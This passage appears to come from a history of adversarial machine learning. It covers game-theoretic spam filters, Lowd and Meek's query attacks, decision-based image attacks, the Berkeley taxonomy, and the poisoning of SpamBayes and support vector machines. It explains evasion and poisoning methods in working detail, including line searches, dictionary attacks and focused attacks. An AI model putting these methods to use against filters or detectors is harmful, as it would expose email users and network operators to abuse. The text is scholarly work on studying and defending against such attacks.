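| Naive Bayes, words added | 481 (2) | 481 (1) | 481 (1) |
| Adversary-aware, words added | 93 (0) | 123 (0) | 164 (0) |
| Naive Bayes, length-priced words | 477 (2) | 477 (1) | 477 (1) |
| Adversary-aware, length-priced words | 94 (0) | 124 (0) | 165 (0) |
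| Naive Bayes, synonyms | 408 (2) | 413 (1) | 414 (1) |
| Adversary-aware, synonyms | 164 (1) | 196 (0) | 229 (0) |

Before the attack, naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages. When the spammer added words, naive Bayes missed all the spam, but the adversary-aware filter missed only 93 messages. A spammer has no reason to alter a message that already gets through, so those 93 were mostly undisguised, and the new filter caught practically all the disguised messages. It did less well when the spammer substituted synonyms. On Email-Data, where most messages were spam, the attack pushed the average utility of naive Bayes below zero.

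The attack also reduced the number of legitimate messages blocked. Dalvi and colleagues explained that a spammer would hardly ever send blatant spam undisguised, so a message that looks like blatant spam is probably legitimate. Here the odd consequence of the formula works in the owner's favour.

These results are very good, but the simulated spammer used exactly the disguises and costs assumed in the filter's model. The experiment shows that the calculation works when the model is right. It included no mail from real spammers responding to the new filter.

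### Why the repeated game oscillates

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for more than a dozen rounds on Ling-Spam, in the add-words scenario. In each round the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and disguised the spam to get past that model. The filter's owner then responded with the adversary-aware method. This filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the game never settled into a stable state, and the owner's average utility kept alternating between two values.

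The cause is the same effect that makes retraining work. Once spammers add "attached" to everything, the next model no longer treats the word as a sign of legitimate mail, and the spammers switch to other words. "Attached" then becomes rare in spam again. Because each model is trained only on the latest round, the following one again treats the word as a sign of legitimate mail, and the spammers return to it.

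Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that something similar happens in a simple modern setting. An attacker and a linear classifier take turns, each making the best reply to the other's last move. Some features are so weak that the attacker can shift their averages to the other class's side. If such a feature has a positive weight in one round, its weight is zero or negative in the next, and vice versa. With enough weak features, the weights can keep flipping forever, even though the game has a Nash equilibrium in which the classifier gives these features zero weight.

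A spam filter built on that principle would ignore the word "attached" instead of repeatedly changing how it treats the word. However, the result does not establish the outcome of the 2004 game, because Balcan and colleagues assumed numerical features, a zero-sum payoff and an attacker who can alter examples from both classes.

### What each player has to know

The model assumes that the spammer knows the filter's word probabilities and that the filter's owner knows the spammer's costs and profits. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that this was unlikely in practice, but thought each side could make a rough guess. They did not test how accurate those guesses had to be.

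Lowd and Meek called the assumption of a perfectly informed attacker "unrealistic" in 2005, because real attackers have to learn about a filter from prior knowledge, observation and experiment. (Lowd was at the same university, and the 2004 paper thanks him for comments on a draft.)

Assuming that the spammer is perfectly informed does little to make the adversary-aware filter safer. A defender can reasonably overestimate an attacker's knowledge when a filter that withstands a well-informed spammer would also withstand an ignorant one. But this filter looks for the one disguise that a perfectly informed spammer would choose, and a less informed spammer will choose a different one. If a spammer adds so many surplus words that the message would still pass without any one of them, the filter does not treat it as more suspicious, because a perfectly informed spammer would have added fewer. Dalvi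 and colleagues also assume that the filter's owner knows the spammer's costs, which is optimistic.

Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that the spammer believes the filter is still plain naive Bayes. A spammer who knew about the new filter could send the original advertisement unaltered, and the filter, if applied exactly as specified, would deliver it. They listed finding the best attack on an adversary-aware filter among their open problems.

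### Later games

Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, looked for the equilibrium where the contest between attacker and defender would settle, instead of the next move. In their game, the attacker chooses how to transform the bad class, and the defender observes this and picks the best classifier. They searched for the equilibrium by simulation, using artificial data with six numerical attributes.

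When the two kinds of error were penalized equally, an attacker who changed nothing earned 0.19 per bad item, on a scale where an undetected item was worth 1. If disguise was free, the attacker could raise this to 0.50, but if disguise reduced profits even moderately, the attacker could earn at most 0.20. Kantarcioglu and colleagues concluded that filters should rely on attributes that are expensive to change, such as the sender's network address, rather than on words. In their game, both players still knew each other's payoffs.

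Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, objected to letting the attacker go first, because the owner has to choose a filter before seeing the spammer's future mail. In their game, the owner commits to a filter first, and the spammer sees it and responds. The owner therefore chooses the filter that will do best after that response. This drops the assumption that the spammer does not know the filter has adapted.

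They also used a more demanding test than the one in 2004. They trained filters on 400 old messages at a time and tested them on real mail that arrived later, in four collections covering periods from about three months to seven years. The best version of their filter did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and worse in 5. The game-based filters had little advantage on the three-month collection, in which the mail had hardly had time to change. Their lead also shrank as the training sets grew.

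A related filter, based on the assumption that both sides move at once, did almost as well as the best one, losing to it in 16 comparisons and beating it in 14. In 2010 Christian Kanzow found a flaw in the proof of the conditions under which such a game has a single Nash equilibrium. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011) derived new conditions in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*. A single equilibrium matters because, if there are several, two players who aim for different ones can both do arbitrarily badly. The theory still required both sides to know both cost functions.

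Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) gave the most direct answer to the problem of knowledge in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*. They still added up the possible original messages, as in the 2004 model, but replaced the spammer's known costs and beliefs with probability distributions. Each original now counts in proportion to the chance that a spammer would have made that change, instead of counting either in full or not at all.

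They tested this on 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with a spammer who could add one word. When the spammer behaved almost as expected, the new filter and the game-theoretic one performed about equally well. As the spammer's beliefs moved further from the expected ones, the new filter did better than the game-theoretic one, and its accuracy stayed above 87%. The new filter performed worse with very wide distributions, so its owner still needs a fair idea of the spammer. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) extended the method beyond naive Bayes and its relatives to other kinds of classifier, including neural networks.

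Researchers have also continued to study games in which the filter moves first. Brückner and Scheffer's solution relied on the spammer having a single best reply. Benfield and colleagues dropped that condition and assumed that, among equally good replies, the spammer picks the one worst for the filter. Their filters beat Brückner and Scheffer's on spam and fake reviews. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) adds a limit on how far the altered message may differ from the original, so that it keeps its sales pitch. $W$ served the same purpose in 2004. Ling-Spam is also still in use, as one of four collections in *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026), which tests whether game-trained filters still work on mail from a different source than their training data.

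## Finding a filter's weak points by querying it: Lowd and Meek, 2005

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer had full knowledge of the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, presented at the KDD conference in August 2005, Lowd and Meek asked how a spammer could get enough of that knowledge by experiment. Their attacker can only submit a message and see whether the filter blocks it, which learning theorists call a membership query.

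### The cheapest message that gets through

As in the 2004 game, every change to the attacker's ideal message $x^a$ has a cost. Lowd and Meek worked with linear costs,

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|,$$

where $a_i$ is the price of changing feature $i$ by one unit. Removing the product's name would have a high price. If every price is 1, which they call a uniform cost, $a(x)$ is the number of words that the spammer adds or disguises.

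The minimal adversarial cost of a classifier $c$ is the cost of the cheapest message that it accepts. With $c(x)=0$ for an accepted message,

$$\text{MAC}(c,a) = \min_{x\,:\,c(x)=0} a(x).$$

The "adversarial classifier reverse engineering" (ACRE) problem is to find a message with this minimum cost by sending queries, starting from one blocked message and one accepted one. A family of classifiers is ACRE learnable if some algorithm always finds such a message with a polynomial number of queries. This means that the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two messages. The family is ACRE $k$-learnable if some algorithm, under the same limit on queries, always finds a message costing at most $k$ times the minimum.

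The ACRE attacker needs to find only one message that gets past the filter and differs little from the spam they want to send. Despite the name "reverse engineering", they do not have to reconstruct the whole classifier or know how it treats other messages. An ordinary learning algorithm, by contrast, tries to predict the right label for most inputs from some distribution.

Finding a good message that the filter accepts can still be harder than building an accurate copy of the filter. Consider a filter with $n$ yes-or-no features that accepts only two of the $2^n$ possible messages. An attacker who has one of them and wants the other, which suits the attacker better, can only guess. Yet a copy of the filter that blocked everything would be wrong about just two messages. Lowd and Meek used this example to show that arbitrary yes-or-no rules are not ACRE learnable in general. Their main results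 concern linear classifiers.

### Numerical features

Suppose a fraud detector adds 2 points for every $100 of a purchase and 1 point for every 100 miles between the shop and the cardholder's home. It flags any purchase that scores more than 10. A thief wants to spend $400 at a shop 600 miles away, which scores 14. The thief does not know the weights or the threshold, but has seen a $100 purchase 200 miles away go through.

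The thief begins with the flagged purchase and changes its features one at a time to match the accepted purchase. Lowering the amount to $100 brings the score to 8, and the purchase goes through. The thief now has two purchases that differ only in the amount, one flagged and one accepted. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness, because it shows whether the feature's weight is positive or negative. Finding one takes at most one query per feature.

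A binary search between the two amounts then finds the boundary at $200. The thief lowers the amount by $100, which puts the purchase below the threshold by the weight of $100, however many points that is. The thief then raises the mileage until the detector flags the purchase, just above 800 miles. An extra 200 miles therefore counts as much as an extra $100. With more features, the attacker repeats this line search for each one.

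Because both the score and the cost are sums, the lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Say that giving up $100 has a cost of 3 and shopping 100 miles closer to the cardholder's home has a cost of 1. The thief should then keep the amount and shop 400 miles closer, at a cost of 4, because cutting the amount to $200 would have a cost of 6.

Line searches find each weight only approximately, but every extra query halves the remaining interval. Lowd and Meek proved that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, an attacker can use polynomially many queries to find an input whose adversarial cost is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum.

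### Words that are either present or absent

Line searches do not work on a word filter. Even deciding whether a word can ever affect whether a message is blocked is hard. Suppose three words have weights 3, 5 and 9, a fourth has weight ½, and the filter blocks messages that score above 12. The fourth word matters because a message containing the words with weights 3 and 9 scores exactly 12, and adding the fourth word gets it blocked. If the threshold is 13, the fourth word never matters, because no combination of the other three adds up to 13.

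With many words, this becomes the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some numbers in a given set add up to a given total. Subset-sum is NP-complete, and Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a feature has a sign witness is too. The problem remains hard even for someone who can read all the weights.

Lowd and Meek's algorithm for yes-or-no features avoids the problem because it works without identifying which words matter. It starts with the accepted message and works back towards the advertisement, counting each word that differs between them as a change. It undoes a single change, or replaces two changes with one new one, whenever the resulting message still gets through. Each success lowers the uniform cost by one. The search stops when neither step works.

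The six-word filter from the first section has a threshold of 3. The advertisement contains "refinance", "free" and "click" and scores 7. Suppose the accepted message contains "report", "seminar" and "attached", so the two differ in all six words. The spammer puts back the three sales words and takes out "report", and the message still gets through, with a score of 2. Taking out either "seminar" or "attached" would get it blocked. The spammer then tries to replace both words with a single change. Misspelling "refinance" is enough, since it lowers the advertisement's score from 7 to 3. The search has found the minimum cost in seven queries. A uniform cost is crude, however, because it counts spoiling the most important word in the advertisement the same as adding "report" at the bottom.

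The result can be worse than the minimum, but never more than twice as expensive. Suppose the advertisement has to lose $G$ points, the best disguise does this with $m$ changes, and the search has stopped at a disguise with more than $2m$. At least one change in the best disguise must remove $G/m$ points or more. In the spammer's disguise no change is superfluous, so without any one of them the rest remove less than $G$. Take $2m$ of the rest and group them into $m$ pairs. At least one pair removes less than $G/m$, and the spammer could replace it with the strong change from the best disguise. The search would have found this swap, so it cannot have stopped there. (If the two disguises share some changes, the argument applies to the ones they do not share.)

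### A thousand runs per setting

Lowd and Meek tried the word algorithm on the two Hotmail filters from their good word experiments, which had almost 290,000 features each. The simulated spammer could use words from only one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words. They ran the algorithm 1,000 times for each filter and list, starting each run from one legitimate and one spam email. They then compared the number of words added or disguised with the true minimum, which they could calculate from the filter's weights.

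Lowd and Meek also made the search faster without losing the guarantee. The program kept a record of changes that had already failed, and it tested only enough pairs to ensure that at least one was average or worse.

The table gives medians, with the largest value in brackets.

| Filter and word list | Words changed | Cost relative to minimum | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 (723) | 1.136 (1.5) | 261,000 (6,472,000) |
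| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 (761) | 1.105 (1.5) | 25,000 (656,000) |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 (759) | 1.120 (1.5) | 23,000 (755,000) |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 (49) | 1.167 (1.5) | 119,000 (646,000) |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 (72) | 1.108 (1.5) | 10,000 (95,000) |
| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 (64) | 1.158 (1.5) | 9,000 (78,000) |

The disguises were much closer to the minimum than the theory guarantees. The typical one changed 11% to 17% more words than necessary, and the worst changed 50% more. Using 1,000 words instead of the whole dictionary cut the median number of queries by about 90%, and against the maximum entropy filter it lengthened the disguise by only two words. Random words worked about as well as common ones, so the spammer did not need to know which words were frequent in Hotmail users' mail.

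The attacks needed many queries. With the full dictionary, the spammer typically had to send 261,000 test messages to get one advertisement past naive Bayes. The strongest good word attack used about 62,000 queries to find a list of words that worked on spam in general. Lowd and Meek said they had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and that a spammer with some knowledge of email could use far fewer queries.

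The table also leaves out the runs that failed at the start. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, the algorithm never found two messages that differed in one word and got different verdicts. The spammer could alter only the body of the message, and other features, such as those from the headers, sometimes determined the verdict. Lowd and Meek expected that altering the subject line or starting from another pair of emails would usually solve this, but they did not report testing either change.

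### Beyond linear filters

The theory assumed that the attacker knew which features the filter used and could construct a message with any combination of them. It also assumed that the filter never changed and that its answers involved no randomness. Lowd and Meek listed cases where these assumptions fail as open questions, along with other types of classifier.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, credited Lowd and Meek with first posing the problem and extended their work on numerical features. They studied classifiers where either the accepted or the blocked inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. One example is an anomaly detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour. Mapping the boundary of a convex set can take exponentially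 many queries, but they showed that evading the classifier with close to the smallest possible change takes only polynomially many, when the size of a change is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature.

They searched over the cost instead of the weights. The attacker picks a cost $C$ and tests the points that reach it by changing only one feature. These points are the corners of the region of inputs costing at most $C$. If the classifier blocks every corner and the blocked set is convex, it must block the whole region, so the minimum cost is higher than $C$. If it accepts a corner, the minimum is $C$ or lower. Either way, the attacker can halve the remaining range of costs and repeat. One version of the method also needed fewer queries against linear classifiers than the 2005 algorithm.

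In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved that if a defender can learn a classifier efficiently, an attacker can efficiently learn a close copy, essentially by training on the classifier's own labels. They called this broader result a significant generalisation of the earlier work. But the copy is only guaranteed to match the original on nearly all typical inputs, and a disguise that needs few changes to the message may be among the exceptions, as with the filter that accepts only two messages.

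Researchers also used the line searches to copy commercial models. In *Adversarial Learning*, finding the weights was a means to evasion, but a company that charges for predictions has reason to keep them secret. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) tested "the Lowd-Meek attack" on linear two-class models that returned only labels. The attack needed about 2,050 queries on average, roughly 50 times as many as one that also used the model's confidence scores. It was the most efficient label-only method tested when there were enough queries for a line search on every feature, but training a copy on well-chosen queries worked better when there were fewer. The attack does not work on models with more than two classes.

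### Query-only attacks before and after 2005

Graham-Cumming's web bugs had already given a spammer feedback from a filter in January 2004, and the idea of finding a boundary by repeated queries was studied in digital watermarking from 1997. A digital watermark is a faint pattern hidden in an image, for example to show who owns it, and a detector reports whether the pattern is present. An attacker queries the detector repeatedly to remove the watermark with as little damage to the image as possible. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) showed that this is mathematically the same problem as evading a classifier, and that researchers in the two fields had developed similar attacks without noticing each other's work. It described one watermarking attack as "very close to the work of Lowd and Meek".

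Image researchers took up the problem again for deep networks, under the name "decision-based attacks". *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, defines the general problem as finding the altered input closest to the original that the classifier gets wrong. This is the minimal adversarial cost with distance as the cost. Minimum-distance attacks with full access to a network use the same formulation.

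*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes the Boundary Attack, which starts with an image that the network already gets wrong, possibly pure noise, and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping a step only if the network still gets the image wrong. Lowd and Meek's word algorithm of 2005 also starts from an input with the desired label and works back towards the original. It comes with a guarantee that the Boundary Attack lacks, but the Boundary Attack works on networks with curved decision boundaries.

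Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) returned to binary search in *HopSkipJumpAttack*. Their method finds a point on the boundary, queries copies of it altered slightly in random directions, and uses the labels to estimate the gradient there. It then takes a step along the estimated gradient and searches back towards the original image. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, dropped the gradient estimate to reduce the number of queries. They report that early decision-based attacks needed about a million queries per image and later ones a few thousand, while theirs was designed for a thousand or fewer. *ADBA* (2024) reduces queries by comparing two directions without locating the boundary exactly in either.

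Brendel and colleagues cite the 2005 work in a sentence that sets it aside as specific to linear or convex-inducing classifiers. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Maho and colleagues cite it, although Maho and colleagues trace the method back to watermarking in 1997. The studies closer to computer security, on evasion and on copying models, all cite it. This is a small sample, but it suggests that the work remained known in security while some image researchers developed similar methods without citing it.

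Most of this research, like the 2005 paper, measures an attack by its total number of queries. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that many real attackers would also need to avoid notice, but left this out of their analysis. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) instead assumes that a security system logs queries and can slow down or cut off a suspicious user. Quiring and colleagues had earlier borrowed a defence of this kind from watermarking. It checks for an unusual number of queries close to the boundary, which is the pattern line searches produce.

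## The Berkeley taxonomy and early poisoning attacks, 2006 to 2012

Barreno and four colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, presented *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* in Taipei in March 2006. Their main example was an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic for signs of a break-in. They suggested several defences, including watching for suspicious queries near a classifier's boundary, but called them speculative and tested none of them. The paper's lasting contribution was a way of classifying attacks, which four of the five expanded in 2010 in *The security of machine learning*.

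### Three axes and eight kinds of attack

The taxonomy describes an attack by its influence, its security violation and its specificity.

Influence describes what the attacker can alter. Causative attacks, or poisoning attacks, alter the training data, while exploratory attacks, such as evasion, do not affect training. Security violation describes the damage. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted, and an availability attack makes the system unusable, usually by getting so much innocent input blocked that people turn the filter off. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, which concern one particular message, to indiscriminate attacks, for which any message from a large class will do.

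The axes are independent, so there are eight combinations. The spam examples in this table follow those that Barreno and colleagues gave in 2010.

| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causative integrity | Send harmless mail containing the words of one planned advertisement, so that the filter learns to accept it | Do the same for an advertisement with many variants, any of which will do |
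| Causative availability | Send spam containing the words of a competitor's bid, so that the filter learns to block the bid | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block normal mail |
| Exploratory integrity | Disguise one particular advertisement | Try disguises on many advertisements and send whichever gets through |
| Exploratory availability | Put one victim's address in the "From" line of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail | Do the same to many people, such as everyone at one organisation |

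In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to advertise with "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" can first send the harmless advice "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words occur cannot distinguish the two messages. The advice has to enter the training data before the campaign starts, and the attack works less well for a word such as "Viagra", which the filter already associates strongly with spam.

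Good word attacks, Lowd and Meek's queries, and most of what real spammers did are exploratory integrity attacks. The padding that Stern and colleagues tested in 2004 is a causative availability attack. Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on learning systems, and suspected that anyone who wants to shut down a service without touching the training data has easier ways to do it. The table's example, a flood of bounces, does not exploit anything the filter has learned.

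They also modeled the contest as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker then chooses a procedure for altering the inputs the classifier will face. In a causative attack, the attacker also chooses a procedure for altering the training data. The influence axis therefore determines which moves are available, and the other two axes determine which errors harm the defender most.

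The taxonomy has no axis for the attacker's knowledge. Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often something about the training data. They justified this by citing the custom in computer security of overestimating attackers rather than underestimating them.

### What survives in NIST's guide

Computer security traditionally has three goals: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The 2006 taxonomy covered only integrity and availability. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in a paper also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added privacy violations, in which an attacker uses a classifier's answers to work out confidential information about its training data.

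Much of the Berkeley taxonomy is still recognisable in the current edition of NIST's guide, AI 100-2, which Vassilev and colleagues completed in March 2025. The influence axis has become the stage of learning at which an attack happens, with poisoning during training and evasion after deployment. Availability, integrity and privacy are still the attacker's goals. Specificity is no longer a main heading, but the guide distinguishes targeted poisoning, which affects a few chosen inputs, from availability poisoning, which degrades a model's performance overall. It also treats the attacker's knowledge and capabilities as separate dimensions. For generative models it adds the goal of misuse, in which an attacker gets a model to do things its developers tried to prevent.

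NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on AI agents but still classifies attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

### How much data it takes to move a detector

The 2006 paper also calculates the effort needed to poison a very simple intrusion detector, which averages its training points and accepts anything within a fixed distance $R$ of that average. The detector retrains repeatedly, adding only points it has accepted. The attacker wants it to accept a particular intrusion that lies more than $R$ from the average.

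In the worst case for the defender, the attacker knows everything about the detector and supplies all the new data. The best plan is to place points at the edge of the accepted region, on the straight line towards the intrusion. When the detector retrains, its centre moves that way, and the attacker can place the next batch a little further out. If the training set grows from $M_{i-1}$ to $M_i$ points in round $i$, the centre moves by $R$ times the new points' share of the total. After $T$ rounds it has moved by this many radii:

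$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(1 - \frac{M_{i-1}}{M_i}\right).$$

Old points hold the centre back. Adding 1% to the training set moves the centre by about 1% of the radius, but 1% of a growing set is a growing number of points. If the detector starts with $N$ innocent points, the attacker must add at least

$$M \ge N\,(e^{D} - 1).$$

With 1,000 innocent points, an attacker must plant at least 1,718 points to move the centre by one radius and at least 19,086 to move it by three. The attacker needs more points if there are fewer rounds of retraining. By the same formula, moving the centre three radii would take about 34,400 points in ten rounds and 255,000 in four.

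The exponential growth favors the defender, but it depends on the detector keeping all its old data. A detector that discards old points to keep up with changing traffic loses much of this protection. The model also leaves out the benign data that would arrive during the attack and make it harder.

The Berkeley group later tried gradual poisoning on a more realistic detector, which learns the normal pattern of traffic across an internet provider's network and flags unusual volumes, such as those of a denial-of-service attack. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the attacker sends junk traffic along the route of the planned attack, and the detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal. When the attacker increased the junk by 5% or 15% a week, the detector began to miss many more attacks within a few weeks. Increases of 1% or 2% a week took much longer to have the same effect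 but were less conspicuous. The researchers called this gradual method the boiling frog attack.

### Poisoning SpamBayes

Michael Kearns and Ming Li had already proved in 1993 that, in general, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$ if an attacker controls a fraction $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the training examples. For an error rate of 5%, that is just under 5% of the data. A particular program may fail when the attacker controls much less of the data.

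In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues imagined an organisation that trains the SpamBayes filter on all its users' mail and retrains it regularly, for instance every week. The attacker can write the body of a message but has little control over the headers. The attack relies on users correctly labelling every attack message as spam, so careful labelling does not prevent it.

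SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a score that depends on the share $s_w$ of spam and the share $h_w$ of legitimate mail that contain it:

$$P(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}.$$

The filter pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value and then combines up to 150 of the most informative words in a message. Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a word occurs in 50 of the legitimate messages and 10 of the spam messages. Its score is 0.17, which is good evidence that a message is legitimate. If 100 attack messages also contain the word, its score rises to 0.68, which is evidence of spam. The same attack would raise the score of a very common word, found in 2,500 legitimate messages and 2,000 spam messages, only from 0.44 to 0.45.

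A word's score does not depend on which other words are in the attack message, so adding more words does not weaken the attack. The most harmful message would contain every possible word. Nelson and colleagues approximated it with what they called a dictionary attack. One version used the 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet postings, which include slang and common misspellings.

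The researchers tested the attacks on a public email collection based on the archive of the energy company Enron. In an inbox of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, 101 attack messages containing the Usenet words made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The spelling dictionary did less damage, but the researchers still considered it enough to make the filter useless.

The 1% figure counts messages, but the attack messages were very large. At 2% of the inbox, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail. When the paper came out, Mason, who had worked on the 2004 report with Stern, wondered on the SpamBayes mailing list how big the messages had to be and suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learns from each one. Mason also found the attack very similar to the one from 2004, which neither the 2008 paper nor the 2010 survey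 cites. Unlike the earlier attack, though, a dictionary attack could come from a single sender.

The focused attack, in contrast, aims at one message that the victim has not yet received. A dishonest contractor, for example, might try to get a rival's bid filtered out by sending the victim spam containing words that the bid will probably use, such as the names of the rival's products and employees. Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages, using an inbox of 5,000 messages and 300 attack messages. (The paper says that 300 is 16% of the inbox, but it is 6%.) When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

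### Rejecting harmful training messages

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). Before the filter learns from a new message, RONI trains two small filters, one with the message and one without it, and compares them on a set of labelled messages. It repeats this with several random samples of mail. If the new message causes too many extra errors, RONI discards it.

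In the 2008 experiment, RONI rejected every dictionary attack message and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. The researchers called these results preliminary, and in 2010 Barreno and colleagues repeated the test with larger samples. The table gives the share of legitimate mail that SpamBayes still labelled as legitimate after training on an inbox of about 1,000 messages. Attack messages made up 1% of the training mail. For the focused attacks, the figures cover only the targeted messages.

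| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97% | 95% |
| Spelling dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Every possible word | 5% | 95% |
| Focused, 10% of words guessed | 78% | 79% |
| Focused, 30% guessed | 30% | 36% |
| Focused, 50% guessed | 6% | 19% |
| Focused, 90% guessed | 0% | 20% |
| Focused, all words guessed | 0% | 21% |

RONI stopped the dictionary attacks completely but did little against the focused ones. It could detect dictionary messages because they worsen the filter's classification of all kinds of mail, including the mail RONI tests on. A focused message targets one future message, and RONI's test mail contains nothing like it. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target, RONI rejected only a quarter of the attack messages.

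The defence also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail and made training roughly a hundred times slower. Barreno and colleagues worried that it might throw out the first examples of a new type of spam, which a filter needs to learn from. The tests used only attacks that were older than the defence. They did not cover an attacker who knew about RONI and spread the dictionary over many more messages, so that no single message did enough harm to be rejected.

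A second defence changed the filter's thresholds rather than its training data. SpamBayes has two thresholds and labels a message "unsure" if its score falls between them. Since a dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, Nelson and colleagues reset both thresholds after each training session, using half of the training mail to choose them. The filter then never labelled legitimate mail as spam. But it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when only 1% of the inbox came from the attacker, so users would have had to sort it themselves.

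### One bad training example

The dictionary attack exploits the way SpamBayes counts words. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed how to calculate a harmful training example for a support vector machine, which does not work by counting.

Their attacker adds one example, $x_c$, with a label of the attacker's choice. The attacker also has a separate set of correctly labelled examples, $(x_k, y_k)$, for measuring the damage. If $f_{x_c}$ is the score function of the support vector machine after training on the original data plus $x_c$, the attacker wants to maximise

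$$L(x_c) = \sum_k \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\big).$$

An example adds nothing to this sum if it lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary, and it adds more the further it lies on the wrong side.

The attack increases this function by following its gradient. Because $x_c$ affects the sum only through training, the attacker has to know how a slight change in $x_c$ alters the trained classifier. In a support vector machine, the weights shift smoothly as long as the same training examples remain support vectors, and a set of linear equations gives the size of the shift. The attacker starts with a copy of a real example under the wrong label, moves it a small step along the gradient, updates the classifier, and repeats until the sum stops growing.

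Biggio and colleagues tested this attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained each classifier on only 100 images to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the runs they show, a single planted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabelling an image without altering it did much less damage. The altered images look like blends of the two digits. In one, the lower part of a 7 has straightened until it resembles a 1.

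These numbers come from individual runs with very small training sets. When the researchers averaged over many runs, the error rose steadily as they planted more images, though the results varied a lot from run to run. They also assumed that the attacker knows all the training data, which they admitted is generally unrealistic. They suggested that a real attacker could collect similar data instead.

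A more serious limitation is that the attack assumes the attacker controls the label. A spammer cannot make users mark a message as legitimate, and the attacks on SpamBayes did not require this. Turning the calculated features back into a real input is also harder for email than for pictures. Biggio and colleagues left both problems open. Their paper won the Test of Time award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022, ten years after they presented it there. In 2013 Biggio and Laskov were among the researchers who applied gradients to evasion.

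### A small community

Blaine Nelson co-wrote the papers on the taxonomy, the SpamBayes attack and the support vector machine attack, and by the last of these had moved from Berkeley to Pavel Laskov's university in Tübingen. Much of the field before 2013 consisted of a few groups with overlapping members, mainly at Berkeley, in Tübingen and at the University of Cagliari in Sardinia, where Battista Biggio worked.

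Researchers had already been discussing how to use machine learning for security, mostly to detect attacks on computers. Chan and Lippmann (2006), introducing a set of journal articles on the subject, mention workshops in 2003 and 2004. A 2007 workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave more attention to attacks on the learning systems themselves. It was called *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, and its announcement already used the phrase "adversarial machine learning". The organisers wanted to find out whether spam filtering, intrusion detection and other applications shared problems and solutions, and to interest more of the NIPS audience in security.

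A special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* grew out of the workshop. In the call for papers, Laskov (2008) wrote that the behaviour of learning systems in adversarial environments was "currently not well understood". Earlier studies had mostly examined attacks on particular applications, and Laskov wanted theory that applied to all of them. Submissions were due in March 2008. The issue, which included the expanded Berkeley taxonomy, came out in November 2010.

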